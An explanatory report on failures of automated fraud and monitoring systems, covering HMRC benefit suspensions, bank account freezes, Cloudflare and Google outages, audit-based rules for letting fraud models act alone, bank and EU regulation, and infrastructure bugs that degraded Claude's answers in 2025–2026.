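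Once the organisation stops checking, the person has to prove that the suspicion is wrong, which is usually harder than checking would have been for the organisation. A clerk could find a claimant's current job in HMRC's own system, but the claimant had to collect papers from an airline, a bank, a school and a doctor. In the Bank of America case, this also reversed the legal burden of proof, because the law requires a bank to show that the customer authorised a disputed transfer.

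Software or a simple procedure can freeze accounts much faster than people can unfreeze them, so appeals pile up. Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts a week, of which 600 belong to honest customers, and its staff can verify 400 people a week. If every honest customer appeals, the queue grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks, 2,000 people are waiting, and the next person to join will wait five weeks. Each false positive now does far more harm than it did in the first week, even though the filter is no less accurate.

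The usual measures of success don't capture this. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct targets for how claimants fared. If an eligible mother gives up halfway through the form, her payments end and the recorded savings rise. Appeals can't fully correct the figures, because they come only from people who persist. By April 2026 HMRC had reopened 507 cases that it first judged ineligible, about 5% of the total, but nobody knows how many other eligible families gave up.

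### The cost of waiting

The fraud in these cases was real. The CFPB accepts that criminals obtained unemployment benefits under false pretences and then falsely reported thefts to get more money. A Bank of America executive told the court that California's state auditor had put fraudulent claims in the state at nearly $10.4 billion by January 2021. U.S. Bank said its freezes followed a 40-fold rise in the benefits it had to distribute, according to Banking Dive. If a bank pays a refund on a false theft report, it may never recover the money.

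HMRC also had a reasonable argument for using travel data. Its older methods missed people who left the country without telling it, and the main alternative was to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, whereas its enquiries affected fewer than 1% of them. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the government for making too little use of data against fraud and error, which cost between £55 billion and £81 billion a year. The National Audit Office also thinks HMRC should keep trying such methods but control the risks better.

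HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims it expected to prove ineligible. The average family receives about £1,900 a year, so the estimate apparently counts more than three years of future payments. The saving depends heavily on the assumption that these families would have kept claiming for that long. Total fraud and error in Child Benefit was still about £270 million in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026), but the rollout began only in August of that year, so the total is weak evidence of whether it worked.

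HMRC could have given everyone a month's notice before stopping payments and still kept most of the estimated £60 million saving. An average family receives about £160 a month, so HMRC would have paid the 9,010 ineligible claimants about £1.45 million more, or 2.4% of the saving. It could have tried to recover that money as a debt. Each month of suspension withheld about £2.3 million from the 14,156 claimants whom HMRC later cleared.

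### When is a reversible hold better than a block?

A hold stops the money while someone checks, whereas a block refuses it outright. (Bank of America used the words differently. In its programme a "freeze" sent the customer to the state agency, and the "block" that replaced it in March 2021 was easier to lift, because the bank itself could verify the customer.)

Whether to hold a payment depends on what would be lost during the check, not on the total amount of fraud. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, L the loss if the organisation keeps paying while it checks, and H the harm to an innocent person if it doesn't. Stopping the payment first is better when

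p × L > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + L)

The amounts for H below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Case | Loss from waiting (L) | Harm to an innocent person (H) | Stop first when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit for a month, family has savings | £160 | £80 | 33% |
| Child Benefit for a month, family borrows | £160 | £160 | 50% |
| Child Benefit for a month, family misses the rent | £160 | £320 | 67% |
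| €180 online purchase, customer confirms by text | €180 | €5 | 3% |
| €180 online purchase, customer cannot confirm | €180 | €60 | 25% |

Once a shop has shipped goods bought with a stolen card, it can rarely get them back, while an honest customer can confirm an order by text message in a minute. Briefly holding a suspicious order therefore makes sense even when most alarms are false. Refusing the order outright needs much stronger evidence, because an honest customer has no quick way to correct the mistake.

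Child Benefit is different because its payments are small and regular, so a month's delay in stopping them costs the state little. If the harm from a suspension equalled the money withheld, the pilot's 61% would have justified suspending payments at once, but the rollout's 38% would not. If the harm were twice the money withheld, neither figure would have justified it. HMRC now gives notice before suspending payments, which suits a benefit of this kind.

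A hold can also cover less money. Bank of America had good reason to delay a suspicious refund, but freezing the whole account cut off the customer's other benefits. The freeze could be justified if the bank suspected the customer had obtained those benefits by fraud, but a disputed cash withdrawal was weak evidence of that.

The harm also grows with time, and not always steadily. A family may manage for two weeks and then miss the rent, and paying the withheld benefit later does not undo an eviction. A hold that takes a month to lift can therefore do as much damage as a block. With the welfare department's model for benefit advances, a caseworker decides and the median delay for a legitimate request is one day, so its holds are much closer to being reversible.

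American law normally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic payment. If the bank needs longer, it can generally take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, but it must credit the disputed amount to the customer in the meantime, so the bank bears the cost of its delay. The CFPB found more than 5,860 cases in which U.S. Bank missed the ten-day limit and either paid the required credit late or did not pay it at all.

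## How often does the fault lie in the software around the model?

Some of the failures described so far had little to do with how a system scored events. On G-REDL, a memory card that had probably filled up kept 667 warnings from reaching the engineers. An error in Bank of America's own process left flagged accounts open for two months. Neither system used a learned model, but learned models depend on the same kind of supporting software.

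Sculley and colleagues made this point in 2015 in a well-known paper on "hidden technical debt" (the later cost of software shortcuts). According to ZenML (2020), which supplies tools for the work around the model, the field had accepted by 2020 that machine learning is only a fraction of the work in a successful project. But the amount of surrounding software does not show how often that software fails.

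### Outages in one of Google's oldest pipelines

The best-known count is in *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020). Papasian and Underwood both worked on keeping Google's services reliable, and they drew on almost 15 years of running some of the company's largest machine learning pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of programs that turns raw data into a working model and its predictions. They classified the outages of one of the largest and oldest pipelines by whether the cause was specific to machine learning, and by whether it came from spreading the work over many computers (a distributed system).

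*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that Google engineers looked at 96 outages and found that 60 (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. In some cases, the program that schedules other programs made a mistake, or a program joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon, another Google engineer, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40% in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*. The other 36 outages in the first count make up 37.5%, which is more than McGlohon's 30%, so a few cases may have been hard to classify.

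The split also depends on how one classifies the faults. The Stanford notes count wrongly joined data as an ordinary software fault, but they count a mismatch between the training software and the live software as specific to machine learning. Both are data-handling mistakes that give the model wrong inputs.

### What an outage log leaves out

Ninety-six outages in almost 15 years is only six or seven a year. Engineers write a report when something visibly breaks, so a slow loss of quality may go unreported. McGlohon describes how, without safeguards, a system stops getting new models or starts using bad ones, its predictions get worse, and users eventually lose trust. If a developer notices the decline on a chart and corrects it by hand, it may never be recorded as an outage. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, adds that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often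 the first to notice an incident.

A small number of missing cases would be enough to change the result. If 24 slow declines caused by the model, fewer than two a year, were missing from the log, the two groups would have 60 cases each.

But not every missing case would be the model's fault. Underwood (2021) says in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, a drop in quality often comes from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting in the live service. The log probably undercounts quiet faults in both the model and the software around it, and nobody knows in what proportion. The study is good evidence about what stops a pipeline, but weaker evidence about what makes its predictions worse.

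### More recent counts

Surveys can pick up problems that never became outages. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 70% had met problems in live systems. Wrong or declining outputs made up 38% of the problems they described, slow responses 25% and infrastructure problems, such as overloaded servers, 14%. Slow responses and infrastructure together therefore made up about as large a share as poor outputs. The surrounding software's share may be larger still, because the researchers counted data in the wrong format under poor outputs. Participants could report only the problems they had noticed, and 23% did not monitor their systems at all.

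Software accounts for a larger share of failures in incident records from one type of service. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, traced about 60% of 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language-model service to the program that runs the models, and about 20% to infrastructure. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists six recurring kinds of pipeline failure, only one of which concerns the model itself, but gives no frequencies.

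These sources use different categories, and none reports separate figures for fraud, intrusion or fault detection. They support the claim that ordinary software causes a large share of visible failures, perhaps more than half, but they don't support a precise figure.

### How a permission change brought down Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a learned model to score each request from 1 to 99. A low score means that the request probably came from a program, or bot, rather than a person. On 18 November 2025 this product brought down much of the network, as Cloudflare (2025) explained in an account published the same day.

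The model relied on a file that listed its inputs. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server so that the detector could keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions. The query retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, it returned columns from only one copy of the table. Afterwards it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the new file listed inputs more than once.

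To run faster, the software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 inputs. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The new file exceeded it, and because the programmers had not written any instructions for that case, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. (The published figures don't quite fit together. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would mean about 120 inputs, but also writes that it had more than 200.)

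Only the newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed. The older version ran without errors but gave every request a score of zero. If a customer had a rule to block requests scoring below 30, it now blocked every request, legitimate or not, although nobody had retrained or altered the model. Most customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed.

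| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appeared on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers routed two services around the newer software, which reduced the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers were confident of the cause and worked on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | They stopped the distribution of new files |
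| 14:30 | A good file reached the whole network, and most traffic recovered |
| 17:06 | All services were working normally |

The automated test detected the failure in three minutes, but people took about two more hours to find the cause, partly because the failure looked like an attack. The database ran on many machines, and the permission change reached them gradually. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if the machine it ran on had the change and a good file otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error.

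Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. Staff worried that the outage was another in a recent series of very large attacks elsewhere on the internet. The first service to show trouble was a data store that depended on the crashed software, so the team spent the first hour and a half trying to control its traffic.

It is unclear how Papasian and Underwood would have classified this outage. A careless query and an unhandled error caused it, but Cloudflare (2026) later called the trigger a failed rollout of its machine learning classifier.

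### Failing open and failing closed

When a detector stops working, the system around it can let events through unchecked (fail open) or stop them (fail closed). Cloudflare's newer software failed closed by accident, because nobody had planned for the error.

Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on what the check protects. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 payments of €60 an hour, earns €6 on each honest one and loses the full €60 on each fraud. At a base rate of 0.2%, failing open for an hour, which means accepting every payment, costs 2 × €60 = €120. Failing closed, which means refusing them all, costs the profit on 998 honest payments, or €5,988. Failing open is cheaper unless the number of frauds rises to about 100 an hour, 50 times the usual number. The shop can therefore keep selling during a short breakdown, but it should restore the detector before thieves notice it is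 off.

Failing closed makes more sense for a login check, because a few hours without access to confidential files usually do less harm than a few hours in which anyone can open them. During the November outage, Cloudflare's Access product, which controls who can enter companies' internal applications, also failed closed. Users who tried to log in saw an error page, and none of them reached an application without passing the check.

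Failing open can also pass the problem to another organisation. In August 2025 PayPal's fraud filter broke down, and unchecked direct debits reached European banks alongside legitimate ones. Banks then stopped payments worth around €10 billion, according to a German newspaper report quoted in the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. The true sum may be much lower, since a banking source quoted in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* put it between hundreds of millions and billions. PayPal later blamed an error in a system update, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits*.

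PayPal's system had failed open, but banks still blocked many customers' payments because they no longer trusted what PayPal sent them. A company that plans to fail open should therefore warn the organisations that rely on its checks, so that they can tighten their own.

### Safe updates and fast updates

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted about 25 minutes. The company was hurrying to protect customers from a weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, when a change to its settings cut off 28% of the applications it serves. Cloudflare already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers. But settings and data files, including the bot detector's list of inputs, went to the whole network within seconds.

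By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed this. A server that can't read a new file now keeps using the last one that worked. If it has no earlier file, the bot detector fails open. Teams have also decided in advance how other critical products should fail. Most changes to settings and data now go out in stages, and software restores the previous version if errors rise. Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. The company is assessing its own work, but the prediction is plausible because the faulty file caused crashes straight away.

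Releasing files in stages delays them, which matters because attackers change their methods quickly. If each new file went to 1% of servers for five minutes, then to 10% for another five, and then to the rest, most customers would always be ten minutes behind the latest information about bots. The trade-off is between this small but permanent delay and a rare outage of about three hours.

Software can count the inputs, look for duplicates and load the file on one test machine within seconds, and any of these checks would have caught the November file. A staged release then protects against crashes that the test machine did not reproduce. It helps much less with an update that makes the scores slightly worse, because such an update causes no software errors and most of the labels that would reveal the problem arrive long after the last stage.

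The December outage is a harder case, because customers were exposed to the React vulnerability until the protection reached them. Cloudflare considers near-instant changes useful but rarely necessary. An operator could keep a fast way to release changes in such emergencies, as long as every server can return to its old settings on its own.

Returning to an old version can fail too. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on Google engineers' experience, reports that many outages at Google followed the release of a poor or incompatible model. Once teams had practised restoring the previous model, they could deal with a bad release within an hour. But in one worldwide outage, new models did not work with older software still in service, and this also slowed the return to the previous version.

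### Three quieter faults

No crash or error page warns anyone when a model receives inputs that look valid but are wrong. This can happen when one program computes an input for training and another computes it in live use. Suppose a fraud model uses the ratio of a payment to the card's average payment. The training program leaves the current payment out of the average, but the live program includes it. A card has nine past payments of €20 each, and a thief now spends €200:

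- in training, the ratio is 200 / 20 = 10
- in live use, the average is (9 × 20 + 200) / 10 = €38, so the ratio is 200 / 38 = 5.3

The live ratio for this card can never reach 10, however much the thief spends. If the model has learned that ratios of 10 or more are suspicious, it will miss the theft. Tests before release won't reveal the fault if they use inputs from the training program.

Another fault occurs when a field from an outside source changes meaning. Suppose a shop tells its payment company how many days ago each customer opened an account. The shop moves to a new website, which counts from the date of the move. A customer of ten years now looks like a newcomer, and the fraud model gives higher risk scores to the shop's most loyal customers. The field still contains a plausible whole number, so it passes a format check, and a drift monitor may raise the same alarm as it would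 for a wave of new customers. Retraining on the new data would lead the model to give little weight to account age, which is a useful clue to fraud when it is recorded correctly.

At Google, the format of a model's live inputs changed, but nobody updated the model. According to O'Reilly, its suggestions became less helpful and users clicked on fewer of them. A fall in clicks shows up quickly, but the same fault in a fraud model might go unnoticed until customers disputed charges.

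Missing data can also cause errors if the software fills the gap with a default value. Cloudflare's customer guide, *Bot scores*, explains that a score of zero means "not computed", but a rule that blocks every score below 30 would treat zero as a sign of a bot. Customers can avoid this by blocking only scores from 1 to 29. On Stripe's scale, where higher scores mean more risk, a default of zero would let every unscored payment through, but Stripe labels those payments "unknown" instead.

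Engineers usually find faults like these by working backwards from a bad prediction. Those in focus groups held by Leest and colleagues described looking for recent changes to code, settings or data formats, and for tables that had failed to update. Most systems record such changes automatically, but one participant complained that nothing automatically links them to shifts on the monitoring charts.

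The Google engineers also recommend a "golden set", a fixed collection of test cases for which people have worked out the expected answers. Running it through the live system before each release can show that something has changed. This check would expose the wrong payment ratio if the cases started from raw payments, but not if they contained ratios that the training program had already computed. It would not catch the shop's new account ages, because the stored cases would still contain the old values.

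## When is there enough evidence to let a system act alone?

A fraud system can run without software faults and still approve or block the wrong payments. Before letting it act without review, a bank needs to know how well the system's scores rank payments from least to most suspicious. The bank also needs recent evidence that payments scoring below a threshold are safe enough to approve automatically, or that those above it are suspicious enough to block automatically.

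A model that ranks cases well can still make unsafe automatic decisions, because the base rate can rise without changing the ranking. If fraud among the approved payments rises from 0.5% to 2%, a bank with a limit of 1% should stop approving such payments automatically, even if AUC, which measures ranking, hasn't changed.

Deng bases a procedure on this distinction. The organisation sets a limit, α, on each of the two errors defined earlier: fraud among approved payments and legitimate payments among blocked ones.

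### Why old labels are not enough

Let O stand for everything the bank has observed up to today, including all inputs and scores, the record of which payments staff audited, and every label that has arrived. Let R be today's error rate among the payments that the system handles automatically. Deng proves that, without some assumption about how outcomes change, no rule based on O can guarantee that

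R ≤ α

for any limit below 100%.

To prove this, suppose a rule uses O to approve some of today's payments automatically. The labels for those payments have not arrived, so O is equally consistent with all of them being honest (R = 0) and all of them being fraudulent (R = 1). Because O is the same in both cases, the rule approves the same payments, and its guarantee is false if they are fraudulent.

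Nobody expects every approved payment to turn fraudulent overnight. The proof shows only that the data can't rule this out, so the bank has to add an assumption that does. Deng's assumption is

R ≤ (average error rate when the audited payments were made) + L × (average age of their labels)

where L is the fastest rise in the error rate that the bank is prepared to assume, such as 0.5 percentage points a month.

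### From random audits to permission

In each period, the software randomly picks a fixed share of events for an investigator to audit, including some that it would otherwise approve or block without review. The choice has to be random so that the audited events represent all the events. The bank may have to release a few blocked payments to learn whether they were fraudulent.

Only labels that have already arrived count as evidence. For each possible threshold, the software counts the audits, n, and the errors among them, k, within a time window that the bank chose in advance. It then calculates an upper bound U on the past error rate. With q = k/n, U is the value of p above q that solves

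n × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. The software tests dozens of thresholds each period, so it divides a small total chance of error among all the tests, much as the Bonferroni correction does.

A threshold passes if

U + L × (average label age) ≤ α

The software uses the highest approve threshold and the lowest block threshold that pass, which automates as many decisions as the evidence supports. If no approve threshold passes, it stops approving payments automatically, and it likewise stops automatic blocking if no block threshold passes. If the approve and block ranges overlap, it keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking. It sends every remaining payment to a person.

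### A case worked by hand

Suppose a bank accepts up to 3% fraud among automatically approved payments. Investigators have audited 1,000 of them and found 10 frauds, an error rate of 1%. For a single test with δ = 5%, the upper bound is almost 2%, so the sampling margin is about one percentage point. The labels are three months old on average, and the bank assumes that the error rises by at most 0.5 points a month. The total is

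1% + 1% + 3 × 0.5% = 3.5%

This is above the limit, so the payments go back to manual review, even though the investigators found only a third as much fraud as the bank was willing to accept.

The bank could audit more payments. About 3,100 audits with the same share of fraud would halve the margin and bring the total down to 3%. Labels with an average age of two months would also bring the total down to 3%. But if the labels were six months old on average, the allowance for age would use up the whole limit, and no number of audits would be enough.

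Using more months of audits reduces the sampling margin but makes the evidence older. If labels take d months to arrive and the bank combines W months of audits, the average age of the audits is d + (W − 1)/2 months. The next table assumes a label delay of one month, 200 audits a month and fraud in 1% of them.

| Months combined | Audits | Average label age | Upper bound | Allowance for age | Total |
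|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 month | 3.8% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 600 | 2 months | 2.3% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3 months | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 1,800 | 5 months | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

Three months is the best of these windows, but it still does not meet the 3% limit. The bank must choose the window before it knows how many errors the audits found, because otherwise it could pick whichever months happened to have few errors.

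### Results on public data

Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets with known labels: the IEEE-CIS online payments, two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++, a collection of Bitcoin transactions. Software simulated the audits, without any investigator, by hiding the labels and then revealing a random 10%, 20% or 30% of them after a delay.

The "zero-drift" results assume that the error rate doesn't change between the audited events and today (L = 0). The last two columns allow it to rise by 1% or 2.5% of the approve limit each period. A period is a day for IEEE-CIS, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for Elliptic++.

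| Dataset | Approve limit | Automated, zero drift | Reviewed by people, zero drift | Automated, 1% allowance | Automated, 2.5% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| European cards | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.4% |
| Elliptic++ | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 73.8% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions. For IEEE-CIS, the 1% allowance means 0.02 percentage points a day, or 0.6 points a month. That cuts automation from 84.4% to 53.0%, so the zero-drift figures are a best case for a business facing criminals who keep adapting.

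Nearly all of these automated decisions were approvals. In the two payment datasets, there was never enough evidence to allow automatic blocking if at most 5% of blocked customers could be honest. This is probably because few payments score high enough to be blocked, so random audits rarely include one.

Deng gives the full record for one day of IEEE-CIS payments. The software had results from 6,643 audited payments, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just inside the 2% limit. The software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to investigators, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent. The labels were about 15 days old on average, so this threshold would have failed if the bank had allowed for the fraud rate rising by more than about 0.2 percentage points a month.

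Audits also take up some of the staff time that automation is meant to save. In another set of runs on the IEEE-CIS data, people had to review 27.0% of payments when the software audited 5%, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. Too few audits leave many payments without enough evidence for automation, while too many make investigators check decisions that are already well supported.

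A simpler rule, which set its thresholds once from earlier audits, did about as well. It needed much less review than Deng's procedure on the European card data (29.1%) and slightly less on Elliptic++ (39.4%), and fraud among its approvals stayed below the limit on average in all three datasets. So the tests don't show that Deng's more careful procedure prevented any harm. The test on the card data could hardly have shown this, because the data cover only two days and the simulated label delay was three hours.

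The hardest part is choosing L. In a separate simulation, Deng set the true error slightly above the limit and counted how often the procedure wrongly allowed automation. This happened in at most 4% of cases with the correct L, in up to 61% with half that value, and in almost all cases with L = 0. Setting L to 1.5 times the correct value made wrong approvals very rare, but it also reduced the chance of approving safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

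Past audits are usually too few to show how fast the error rate can rise. In Deng's datasets, the largest past increases consistent with the audits were typically 8 to 16 times the entire limit. Management therefore has to set L by judgement. Even so, a bank that writes down its assumption, such as "at most 0.2 points a month", can check it against the labels when they arrive.

### Silent trials, split traffic, caps and rollback

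Operators more often use simpler safeguards when they introduce or change a model. One is to run the new model silently beside the old one. Both score every live payment, but only the old model's scores have any effect. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors, and the payments company Adyen calls its silent models "ghosts".

A silent trial can reveal crashes, slow responses, missing inputs and a threshold that would block ten times as many payments as before, all without affecting customers. It can also show whether the old or new model was right on some of the payments where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 payments. The old model approved 600 that the new one would have blocked, and the labels for these will eventually arrive. The old model blocked the other 400, so the trial can't show which model was right about them. The trial also can't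 show how thieves, customers or the call centre would respond to the new model's decisions.

The operator can fill part of this gap by sending a random share of customers to the new model and letting it act. This can catch harm that appears only once decisions take effect, such as a rise in abandoned purchases or calls from angry customers. One approach that Solozobov reviews keeps two or three candidate models in parallel and gives each challenger a fraction of the traffic.

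But small differences take a long time to show. If 5% of 100,000 daily payments go to the new model and 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, it receives about ten frauds a day, or 300 in 30 days. If it caught 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the bank would also have to wait for the last labels. Payments that either model blocks still have no labels. Thieves may also discover that some cards get through more easily and use those cards more, which would concentrate fraud on the weaker model.

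A cap limits how many actions the system may take in a given time. Suppose a fraud system normally blocks 100 payments a day and the bank caps it at 200. If a fault gives every payment a high score, the system blocks 200 payments that day instead of all 100,000, and the bank doesn't need labels for this to work. HMRC used such a cap when it restarted its Child Benefit enquiries, with at most 50 a week.

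A cap doesn't prevent wrong decisions when the number of blocks is normal. If the number of honest customers among the 100 daily blocks rises from 10 to 60, the total stays the same and the cap has no effect. The bank must also decide what to do with the 201st payment, the first one over the cap. Sending it to an investigator works until the queue fills up. Approving it could let fraud through during a real attack, when the system should block more payments than usual.

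Automatic rollback restores the previous version of a model or its settings when a measurement crosses a limit. It works well against faults that appear soon after a release, such as crashes or a sudden jump in blocked payments, because it can act before anyone finds the cause. But it can only respond to what it measures. If the first sign of trouble is a rise in disputed payments two months later, rollback comes too late for the customers and shops already affected.

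The previous version may also be no better. If thieves have learned to imitate grocery shopping, both versions may miss the new fraud. Rollback can even make matters worse, for example if a new model blocks more payments because an attack has begun and the software classifies the increase as a fault.

### What American bank guidance asks for

For 15 years, the main American text on this subject was the 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it jointly, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It told banks to keep monitoring their models and to compare outputs with actual outcomes, but, as Solozobov notes, it did not explain how to do this when outcomes arrive months late.

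On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced it with new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the comparison with real outcomes and the continuing checks. Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, which leaves room for caps and small traffic splits. The guidance sets no minimum number of outcomes and no maximum age for them, so the bank would choose both Deng's α and L.

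The three regulators' guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance covers learned fraud models but not simple fixed rules. The one publicly described indicator in Bank of America's Fraud Filter, which rejected any disputed transaction made with a PIN, would probably not count as a model. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses, reporting errors and poor decisions by the bank. It doesn't discuss harm to honest customers, such as being unable to pay the rent. Separate laws protect those customers, for example by setting time limits for investigating disputed payments.

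The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess these systems, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework covers human approval for consequential decisions and ways to suspend a system and reverse harmful actions. It creates no new requirements, but the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators were already asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down their agents.

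### European rules on automated decisions and fraud detection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Freezing an account that holds someone's wages could well meet that test, while declining a single purchase usually would not.

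In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. A company therefore can't always escape the article by having a clerk approve decisions based on the score. The article still allows fully automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. The regulation's preamble names fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise them. For contracts and consent, the person must still be able to ask for a human review and contest the decision. Openlayer, which sells software for monitoring AI, takes the ruling to mean that scoring systems must have human oversight built in, which is roughly right as advice but leaves out these exceptions.

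The EU AI Act instead applies its main duties to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. Such a system stays outside the credit category even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering systems aren't exempt, but they are high-risk under the credit category only if they also assess creditworthiness.

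Public benefits are treated more strictly. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes them to a caseworker, who makes the decision. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The British model for Universal Credit advances works similarly, although the Act doesn't apply to DWP. A card system that blocks payments with no human involvement is normally not high-risk. The classification depends more on what people stand to lose than on whether a person reviews each case. That makes sense for a family waiting for benefits, but it overlooks the harm to the family if a bank freezes the account the benefits are paid into.

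The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, even though MiDAS made findings of fraud automatically.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

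## Which of these lessons hold for newer AI systems?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to run programs or send emails. Companies have run these systems at scale for only a few years, so there are few audits or court findings about them. Naveed and colleagues found that evidence on monitoring them comes mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. Much of what follows therefore relies on companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

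### Declines that the tests missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

From 5 August, the software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across the servers, and the share began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than average.

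In late August, a wrong setting made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had also been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This error could exclude the most likely next word. Anthropic finished rolling out the fixes on 18 September, more than six weeks after the first fault began.

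Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

A fault that affects few requests also barely moves an average. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by

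0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If engineers run the test on a correctly configured server, the score doesn't fall. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live service.

The faults lay outside the model, as they did at Cloudflare, but there was no crash to alert anyone. A second decline at Anthropic, in March and April 2026, also came from the surrounding software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its products:

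| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

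Anthropic had spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short and found no problem. When engineers later ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

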